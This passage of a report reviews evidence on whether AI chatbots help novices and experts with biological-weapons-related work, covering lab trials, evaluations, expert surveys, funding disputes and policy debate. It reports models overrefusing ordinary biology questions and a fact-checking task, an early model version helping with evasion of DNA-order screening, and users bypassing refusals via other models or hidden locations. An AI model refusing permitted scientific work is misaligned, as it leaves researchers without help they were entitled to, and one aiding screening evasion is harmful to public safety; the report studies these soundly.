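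They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which put the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. This uses the scarce data better than counting nine finishers. But they chose the analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

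Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with chatbots and five without. If two more people with chatbots had finished, journalists might have reported that chatbots helped a little. With so few finishers, the useful question is how large an effect the trial could have missed.

Suppose that chatbots really doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%. In groups of this size, about ten people with chatbots and five without would finish on average. The true gap is 6.6 percentage points, but the gap that researchers measure also depends on luck. The usual size of that chance variation, the standard error, is about 4.8 points:

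√(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 ÷ 77) ≈ 0.048

To count as significant on an ordinary two-sided test, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.4 points. A true gap of 6.6 points falls short of that. The trial would therefore detect the doubling only if luck happened to add another 2.8 points or more, and the chance of that is about 28%. The same calculation for larger effects gives:

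| True effect of chatbots | Share finishing with chatbots | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | 13% | 28% |
| Success rate triples | 20% | 69% |
| Success rate rises fivefold | 33% | 99% |

These figures are approximate because the method works less well when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their figures are probably a little higher because they tested only for improvement.

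The trial is therefore strong evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but only weak evidence that they did not double the chance of success. Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It had planned for success rates of 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and groups of 75 would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than its advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

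A doubling would still matter to a government, because twice as many people could do the work, but it would not support the claim that a chatbot can turn anyone into a virologist.

Five people in the internet group, with little training, no teacher and no chatbot, completed the core tasks in 156 hours or less. This means that part of the danger existed before chatbots, and that controls on equipment and custom DNA have a purpose even if chatbots add nothing. It doesn't mean the five could have made a dangerous virus, because Active Site supplied the laboratory, the materials and ready-made pieces of DNA, simplified some of the work, and let people do the steps as separate exercises.

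### Lack of skill or bad advice?

People who believed that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle could take the trial as confirmation, because the novices failed even with models that did well on written tests. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to check whether the novices had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at DNA assembly, the one task in which the chatbot group had done worse. Participants had to make a plan at the computer and then carry it out at the laboratory bench. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 got as far as asking for materials. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. On those numbers, about four in five of those with a good plan failed at the bench.

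The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 of the 60 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 20% success rate among all 60. The chat logs showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

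The correction changes the estimate of what a better model might do. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done in the lab.

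They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a future trial could find more uplift. This finding is better evidence than the usual claim that next year's models will be more dangerous, because it concerns specific mistakes at known steps. Greater uplift is still a prediction, though, because nobody tested the corrected advice on novices.

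Skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like when done well. Hong and colleagues also found that chatbot users became less confident that the models were useful between the second week and the eighth, while people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

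These results support half of Brent and McKelvey's argument. Growing human cells was supposed to depend heavily on apprenticeship, yet more than half of the novices without a chatbot taught themselves to do it, which supports the claim that experts overrate tacit knowledge. But novices with newer models gained little and received a good deal of wrong advice, so the results do not support the claim that the models of 2024 had already made the difference.

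One organisation, SecureBio, helped produce much of this evidence. It wrote the virology test and worked on both the reanalysis and the study by Zhang and colleagues. Because SecureBio exists to prevent pandemics, it has some reason to find a reassuring trial less reassuring than it looked. But the reanalysis uses counts from notebooks that other researchers could check, and it makes the models of 2025 look worse.

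### Better answers at the computer

Novices gained much more away from the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a desk. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They mostly did one long computer task each, either with chatbots or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

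With chatbots, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat experts who had used only the internet. About 90% of the novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A ratio can make a gain sound larger than it is. Someone who improves from 5% to 20% is four times as accurate and still wrong most of the time. Another reason for caution is that novices can copy a chatbot's answer to a written question, which they can't do with lab work such as growing healthy cells. Uplift on written questions therefore partly measures how faithfully people pass on what the model tells them. The chatbots working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some participants seem to have ignored good advice or asked for it badly.

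The best public evidence on whether AI helps experts comes from AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The twelve who had Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, where 1 is a perfect plan, and the six who had only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant despite the small comparison group.

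None of the plans would have worked. The graders had a list of 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, and the best plan contained two. Anthropic pointed out that even experts would find a perfect plan difficult to carry out.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model, and they typically said it saved them meaningful time. None thought it matched a world-leading expert. Several said it helped most in the areas they knew least about, though one suspected they couldn't see its mistakes there.

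The models released in November 2026 continue the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that without the model the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher danger level, but he complains that Anthropic did not make clear what score would count as reaching it. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability soon enough.

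OpenAI gave outsiders early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biological ability. More worryingly, an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

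*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two other tests of the model. OpenAI asked it to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory workflow it could carry out in simulation. Both tests are closer to real research than multiple-choice questions are, but neither measures uplift, because no human novices take part.

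### Why the studies disagree

Four of these studies compared people with and without an AI model:

| Study | People | Models | Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory | 3 of 5 finished | 1 of 5 finished |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory | 4 of 77 finished | 5 of 76 finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | |
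| Anthropic | 18 biologists with PhDs | Claude Mythos Preview | Written plan | Scored 0.64 | Scored 0.37 |

The difference between the two larger studies' results comes mostly from the task. Both gave novices models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. One found that AI made novices four times as accurate on desk-based tasks, while the other found no significant gain in completing laboratory work. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude in their review that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. They also warn against comparing the estimates directly. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't conflict.

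Written tests also simplify laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw data. OpenAI built it because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, which tests built around selected charts and images may miss.

The distinction between digital and physical work may not last. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model. A person with access to such a robot would need less laboratory skill, so the large gains on digital tasks would matter more. Few would-be attackers have a robot laboratory today, but some commercial laboratories do the work for customers, which makes their checks on those customers more important.

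Differences between users matter too. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question, while a novice may spend a week following it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could gain more than complete beginners for this reason. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts improved more than students, but they also had a less restricted model. When Hong and colleagues looked at cell growing in Active Site's trial, they found no sign that chatbots gave more help to participants with more biology experience, but all the participants were close to beginners.

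The evidence is therefore thinnest for trained people who lack one particular skill, perhaps the group that governments should worry about most. Anthropic's biologists wrote plans but did not carry them out. The essay for METR calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but acknowledges that these will be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and it is not obvious how to define success in work that nobody has done before.

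The results also depend on what researchers count as success, more than most headlines suggest. Studies tend to find that AI helps when they give credit for partial progress, but find little benefit when they measure only whether anyone completed the task. In Active Site's trial, the chatbot group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps but slightly less likely to finish. In Anthropic's study, biologists wrote much better plans with AI, though all of those plans would still have failed.

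Partial progress is the better measure for spotting a trend because it changes before anyone succeeds, but completion is the better measure of present danger, since an attacker who has solved 14 of 18 problems has no weapon. Someone can therefore alarm an audience by quoting partial progress, or reassure it by quoting completion, without saying anything false.

Studies also use different baselines. Active Site compared chatbots with the internet of 2025. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Both choices are reasonable, but the 2023 baseline can show a large benefit even if the newest model offers little more than the one before it.

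Differences in model dates explain less of the disagreement among the studies than one might expect. Brent and McKelvey, who were the most alarmed, used the oldest models. Dates matter more for how long a study's results stay current. According to the essay for METR, companies released four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The essay argues for running such trials every six months, with quicker written tests in between, and Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its own.

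Repeating the study with the models of 2026 would settle much of the argument. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that bad advice held the novices back, the new group should do clearly better at assembling DNA than the 2025 group, in which 12 of 77 succeeded. If the new group starts with correct plans and still fails at about the same rate, that would suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back even with newer models.

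## Did scientists lose trust in the claims, or in the field?

Weak results from studies like Active Site's could lead scientists to decide that chatbots matter less than they had feared, or that the people who raised the alarm are unreliable about biosecurity in general. There is much more evidence of the first reaction. The doubts that go beyond chatbots are mostly about who pays for the research and who gains from the warnings.

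### Before and after the laboratory trial

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Active Site's trial with 153 novices before the results were in. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were experts in virology. Most of them overestimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

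| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert came between the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists overestimated the most, mainly because they misjudged how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, but about 7% did. They thought chatbots would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' experience may have made them forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners. This reading is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

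Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, once the respondents knew the trial's result and each other's forecasts, 65 of them answered again. Their median estimate had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people (40%) had lowered their estimate, 30 had kept it and nine had raised it, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down.

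The estimates varied very widely around these medians. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the trial and how much to seeing everyone else's answers.

The drop was small because the respondents thought the risk depends on much more than novices' laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with chatbots succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Even then, their median estimate of the risk rose only to 0.7%. They also expected slow progress, with a median forecast that 7% of the chatbot group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

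The case for prevention is still strong at the lower figure. If the damage were $1 trillion, a 0.2% chance of it would be an expected loss of $2 billion in that year.

These findings concern belief in the risk. Parry and colleagues did not ask whether people still trusted biosecurity experts, or whether governments should spend more or less on prevention. Belief in the risk and trust in the field can change independently. A virologist might lower their estimate of the risk but trust the field more, because researchers who worried about AI had run an expensive trial and published a result that did not support their fears. Another might keep the same estimate and resent having been frightened. Finding out how common each reaction is would require a survey of a large sample of ordinary biologists. Most of the people in this survey worked on biological risks or were professional forecasters.

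### Sceptics who want more biosecurity

Interviews and essays give a better idea of what the sceptics doubt. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked biosecurity experts whether advances in AI had changed their priorities, and published answers from twelve of them in *Anonymous answers* about a year later. One expert mentions the AI summit that Rishi Sunak hosted as British prime minister, so the interviews probably date from around the end of 2023.

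The harshest of the twelve experts found ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and dismissed claims that chatbots would widen access to dangerous biology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". But the same expert wanted the US government to pay for better screening of DNA orders, starting "yesterday". The expert's concern was AI tools for designing proteins, which may soon produce dangerous sequences that today's screening could miss because they resemble no known pathogen.

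At the other end, an expert who had shifted their work towards AI saw "a unique policy window" because governments had begun to take an interest. But this expert thought the most effective solution might be screening DNA orders and customers rather than regulating AI. Although the two experts disagreed completely about chatbots, they wanted much the same thing from government.

A third expert came closer to general distrust. This person had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism, and found the talk about AI "a little too alarmist". But they mainly blamed people from the technology world, who they thought had long underestimated how hard biology is to misuse. They also conceded that some of the AI tools were potentially very powerful.

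The interviews also suggest a problem unrelated to lost credibility, which is that biosecurity can lose people who believe the warnings. One expert knew several people who had left biosecurity altogether in the previous year to work on AI because they believed the warnings, and thought this might be a mistake if it lasted.

The named sceptics follow a similar pattern. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists, told Semafor in 2023 that people imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties of those who have to use them. She argued that each stage of making a weapon needs different, highly trained specialists. By May 2026 she had sharpened the argument, pointing out in The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help will not know when it is giving them bad advice. Michael Imperiale,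 an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, adds that getting a virus to grow takes more than putting its genetic material into cells.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument fits the Active Site trial well, since the chatbots often gave novices plausible but wrong answers. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told The Economist that people who relied heavily on the chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. But her argument weakens as the advice improves, and Torres thinks newer models make fewer of these mistakes. It is also weaker for trained people, who can spot bad advice. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Luca Righetti, who also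 worked on the trial, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus at all.

Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, is more sceptical than any of them. He asks why an angry loner would attempt a biological attack when he could buy a rifle, and which terrorist groups want biological weapons. Following a 2005 critique by Milton Leitenberg, he lists five things an attacker must do: get the right strain of a pathogen, handle it safely, grow it properly, store it and produce enough of it, and spread it. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle three, but says that articles warning about AI always leave out getting the right strain and spreading it.

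This is a useful correction to the idea that attackers lack only information, but it applies better to anthrax than to a pandemic. A contagious disease spreads largely on its own once a few people have it. The 2016 horsepox work also showed that a laboratory could get a virus by ordering DNA, so the difficulty of obtaining one depends partly on how well suppliers check their customers. The sceptics also disagree with one another. Mauroni thinks AI could help with handling and growing a pathogen, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that kind of work takes hands-on experience.

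Mauroni's doubts are about deliberate attacks by amateurs, which are only one part of biosecurity, and he still wants governments to take disease seriously. He contrasts the remote chance of an AI-assisted attack with the much greater chance of a natural pandemic that could affect tens of millions of people, and suggests that the money should go to preparing for the pandemic. He would also rather invest in broad, standard security measures for laboratories than worry about AI models. Following his suggestion would move some money from programmes against bioterrorism to pandemic preparedness.

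Others make the same point without his scorn. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of CSET agreed, saying that extra effort would achieve most by closing the basic gaps in biosecurity. She also noted that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge has stopped people.

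Stephen Turner, who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence and now works at the University of Virginia, is sceptical of the tests of AI models but does not doubt the danger itself. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews several hundred papers to assess how far these tests are from estimating real danger. Semafor reported that he has warned that AI is lowering the barriers to biological engineering, and he warmly praises the people who study AI and biosecurity.

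Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan in February to govern certain data on infectious diseases much as hospitals govern health records, so that nobody can use the data to train an AI model to design deadly viruses. This support suggests that many scientists still trust the field, though a list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

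The same is true of almost everyone in these interviews. A journalist looking for a biosecurity expert's opinion will not find the biologists who stopped paying attention to the field years ago.

### Who pays for the research?

The sharpest early attack on the people making the claims came from an anonymous blogger. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked the citations on biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper had argued that some AI models would be too dangerous to release openly, which lets anyone download them, change them and remove their safeguards.

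1a3orn proposed that such evidence must show both that a chatbot offers information people could not easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. None of the citations provided good evidence on either point. Some were essays that left the question open, and others were statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see. A surprising number traced back to one experiment, the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. 1a3orn did not claim that there was no evidence at all, but thought the paper's many footnotes made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

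This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2023. 1a3orn also examined a newer experiment on whether open models would help people obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and it too lacked a group with only a search engine. One of its researchers later agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, but still held that future open models would widen access to dangerous pathogens. Readers of the blog post objected that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing open models, and that one of its footnotes said these might not be too risky.

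1a3orn's more serious charge was about money. Almost all the papers that the post criticised had some link to Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The foundation may have wanted to know the truth, but the researchers forgot the comparison groups and policy writers then unintentionally overstated the results. Or the foundation may have funded the papers so that policy writers could cite them. The truth might also lie somewhere in between.

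Smith, who replied to the post, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research which argued that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. The RAND study of January 2024 is stronger evidence that the funder did not support only alarming findings. Brendan Bordelon reported in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Politico, December 2023) that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Within weeks, RAND published a null result and publicised it in stronger terms than its data allowed. 1a3orn's complaint that the research of 2023 could not have come out any other way plainly does not apply to the research since.

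Money can still influence which questions people study. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophes to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first of those grants, in 2016, and that it had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. It is hard to judge between the two accounts from outside. But they are partly compatible, because a centre's leaders can care about catastrophes for their own reasons and still learn which topics get funded.

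Politico spoke to more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity. Several would talk only anonymously because they feared losing funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is any risk at all. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, another Politico report from 2023, had found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If people with doubts keep quiet to protect their grants, a count of public sceptics will be too low. But anonymous complaints are hard to check, and some of the people who made these may have been competing for the same attention and money.

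Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that evidence on catastrophes is always limited because they have not happened yet. He said critics had also derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative before COVID-19 arrived. This is a good defence of the pandemic work but a weaker one of any particular claim about chatbots, because researchers can test such a claim without waiting for a catastrophe.

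The report also contains a small example of spillover in a neighbouring field. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, used to describe his work as AI safety. He kept doing the work but dropped the label, which he called "a tainted word", because effective altruists had come to dominate the subject. None of the biosecurity researchers in the report said anything similar about biosecurity. They were angry with the effective altruists, and some thought the money was pulling their field away from problems with better evidence.

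### Do frightening claims help AI companies?

AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of their products, since the warnings also advertise how capable the products are. Strict rules might also keep out smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took this view when researchers warned about open models in 2023. According to The Decoder, he thought that the risks were overstated and that regulation would hand control of AI to a few corporations. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it had as much at stake as the companies he criticised.

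The suspicion has lasted. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were asking Congress for safeguards against biological weapons. In September, Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist with a popular newsletter, asked whether the latest warnings were a ploy to raise the value of AI companies before they sold shares to the public, or a distraction from complaints about their power and use of resources. She answered, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), that she didn't know and that the truth was probably somewhere in the middle.

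However, the companies have given up some business to act on their warnings. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cybersecurity work, until the company could deal with the risks. A company that warned of dangers purely for publicity would have little reason to restrict access to one of its best products. Safeguards against biological misuse also turn away paying customers, including many biologists.

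These costs are a reason to think that the companies mostly believe what they say, but they don't show that the companies are right. A firm can also believe a warning while noticing that it is good for business. The simplest remedy for an outsider is to give most weight to evidence that the company did not produce, or that others can check.

This remedy has limits for biological weapons. According to The Economist, researchers who made the components of a weapon to prove that AI had helped them would probably violate the treaty against biological weapons. A team at Microsoft used AI to design 76,000 altered DNA sequences that might get past screening, but did not make any of them to see whether they worked, after a warning that this could look like weapons development. Sceptics who ask for direct proof are sometimes asking for an experiment that nobody can legally do. But researchers can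 still use harmless stand-ins, as Active Site did, and let outsiders see the methods.

### How health writers took Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for work that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. The work concerned chikungunya, bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and toxins. Céline Gounder, a doctor who writes about public health, covered the report the same day in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), for which she asked several specialists what they thought of the cases.

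Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought it impossible to tell from the report whether any of the research was linked to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens were existing threats to public health, so research on them was not suspicious in itself. Military involvement was not proof either, since the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Some users had hidden their location to reach models that Anthropic does not offer in their country. Koblentz said this might be a sign of secrecy, or the scientists might just have wanted the best tools for their careers. To judge, he would need to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding.

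Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins credited Anthropic with catching the cases and publishing them. He was more troubled that both steps were voluntary, because no US policy requires companies to assess such risks. Gounder drew a similar lesson and added that one group had turned to an AI model with weaker safeguards when Claude refused to help. Koblentz and Inglesby disagreed with some of the alarm around the report, but both took it and its subject seriously.

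Other writers were less careful than the specialists. Jetelina introduced the five cases by saying that some people were already trying to use AI to do harm. Anthropic had not claimed this much. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that the company could not be certain whether the users intended harm or were doing legitimate science. Jetelina did go on to explain that AI speeds up the search for knowledge but does not remove the need for physical laboratory work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios article from the following morning, had an unqualified headline.

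Readers could also get quite different impressions of the same number. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips described these as involving potentially concerning activity. Gounder explained that Anthropic was looking at institutions linked to hostile states, and that most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only McPhillips's account might picture 35 attempted weapons programmes in a month.

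The timing made calm discussion harder. Leading figures in AI were warning that September that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jetelina's article opens with those warnings before turning to biology. MIT Technology Review's *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* (2026) noted that quite a few scientists thought current safeguards were enough. A reader who finds talk of extinction absurd may well dismiss the five cases too, although they don't depend on any claim about extinction.

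So the health writers did not react with general distrust. If anything, some believed more than Anthropic had claimed. This is also a risk, because a writer who tells readers that people are using AI to make weapons may have to retract the claim if the users turn out to have been ordinary virologists.

### When the chatbot refuses a biologist

Many biologists encounter the AI claim in a more irritating way, when a chatbot refuses to answer their questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes Claude's safeguards as erratic and at times "comically strict". One version refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week.

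Constantinides and Quick then ran a small test. They asked several models how a soap-like compound helps laboratories remove human cells from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find the microbes causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored its answer 75%. He gave 85% to the best answers from two open Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test used one question and one marker, so it is weak evidence of which model is best, but it shows that a refusal can achieve almost nothing when an openly available model answers just as well.

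The safeguards also hinder people who work on biosecurity. Turner tried to use a team of AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he checked the paper himself.

Constantinides and Quick say that the situation has improved, although they see Opus 5.5 as a step backwards. They blame Anthropic's filters and don't criticize biosecurity as a field. But they give "biosecurity" as the reason for the refusals, and a biologist who rarely encounters the subject elsewhere may come to associate the word with a tool that refuses to explain soap. Such resentment could grow even if the fears about AI are correct, as long as the filters keep stopping the wrong people.

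Constantinides and Quick advise researchers whose work sets off the filters to keep a second model ready. The chikungunya group in Anthropic's report did the same when Claude refused its request.

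## How did policymakers use the mixed results?

Most scientists who doubted the claim about chatbots still wanted better biosecurity. In 2024 opponents of AI regulation used the RAND and OpenAI studies to argue against rules for AI companies but not against biosecurity, although politicians could have used a null result to justify inaction there too. American biosecurity policy suffered its clearest setback in 2025, when the requirement to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders ended along with President Biden's AI policy.

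### A lesson about AI regulation

In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that tends to oppose new rules on technology, recalled that experts had told policymakers in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Some legislators cited biological threats when they called for a federal agency to oversee AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open models. Then RAND, OpenAI and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology looked more closely and found little or no added risk. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without making anyone much safer from disease.

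Some of this was fair, since the public evidence of 2023 had no comparison groups and a ban on open models would have been a drastic response to it. But ITIF overstated how settled the later evidence was. It quoted RAND's strongest wording, that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a terrorist attack, although RAND's exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The commission's statement also gave ITIF less support than it seemed to. It comes from *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short NSCEB staff paper that does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The staff cited a magazine article and RAND's study for the sentence that ITIF quoted. Two of ITIF's three sources therefore drew on results from RAND's twelve teams.

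The staff were also more cautious than ITIF's account suggests. They limited their judgement to chatbots "at this time", noted that few studies had measured the risk, and urged developers to think about safeguards before the models became more sophisticated. The only risk they listed for an amateur with a chatbot was that the amateur might wrongly believe they knew enough to make a weapon. They worried more about experts who use AI tools designed for biology.

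ITIF's advice to wait for better evidence now looks only partly right. Within 15 months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their safeguards, and a legislature that started work only then would have been late. But Active Site's trial later found that AI gave novices no significant benefit in the laboratory, so ITIF's doubts about untrained attackers have held up fairly well.

ITIF welcomed a move towards "clarifying and strengthening existing policies related to biosecurity and biosafety oversight". It liked these policies because they are technology neutral, meaning that they apply however an attacker gets their information. Many biosecurity experts already wanted similar policies. ITIF did not argue that people who had exaggerated the danger of chatbots deserved less trust on DNA orders or laboratory safety.

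By August 2024, some of those experts were asking for safeguards on a different kind of AI, models trained on genetic sequences. *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (Axios, 2024) covered their request and also reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere thought chatbots did not increase the risk. The two positions are compatible, because a study of chatbots does not show what a model trained on genetic data can do. But a busy legislator could have concluded that the experts had lost one argument about AI and moved on to another.

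### California's safety bill

Opponents of regulation could use the null results to argue against a specific bill, California's SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and to take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable catastrophes, such as the creation of biological weapons. Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down.

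Opponents did make a charge similar to ITIF's. They called the bill's basis alarmist fantasy, and Courthouse News reported that its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told a hearing they had called it "sci-fi". But the charge covered biological threats as well as attacks on power grids and banks, so it did not depend on any study of biology.

Someone could have held the more specific objections to the bill even if RAND had found that chatbots made attack plans much better. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2024) commentary describes the argument by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, that few people would build on an open model if its developer might have to shut it down, and that universities would suffer most. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also criticised the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists further disputes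 over how sure a developer had to be that a model was safe, what would count as perjury, and which developers the bill covered.

The bill's supporters could also make their case if the studies were right. Kevin Esvelt, who had helped raise the alarm in 2023, told the hearing that current models still made errors that would send an attacker down the wrong path. He said models might become dangerous enough in two to five years, between 2026 and 2029. He wanted the law because of this forecast, and he had already accepted the most that a null result could show about the models of the day.

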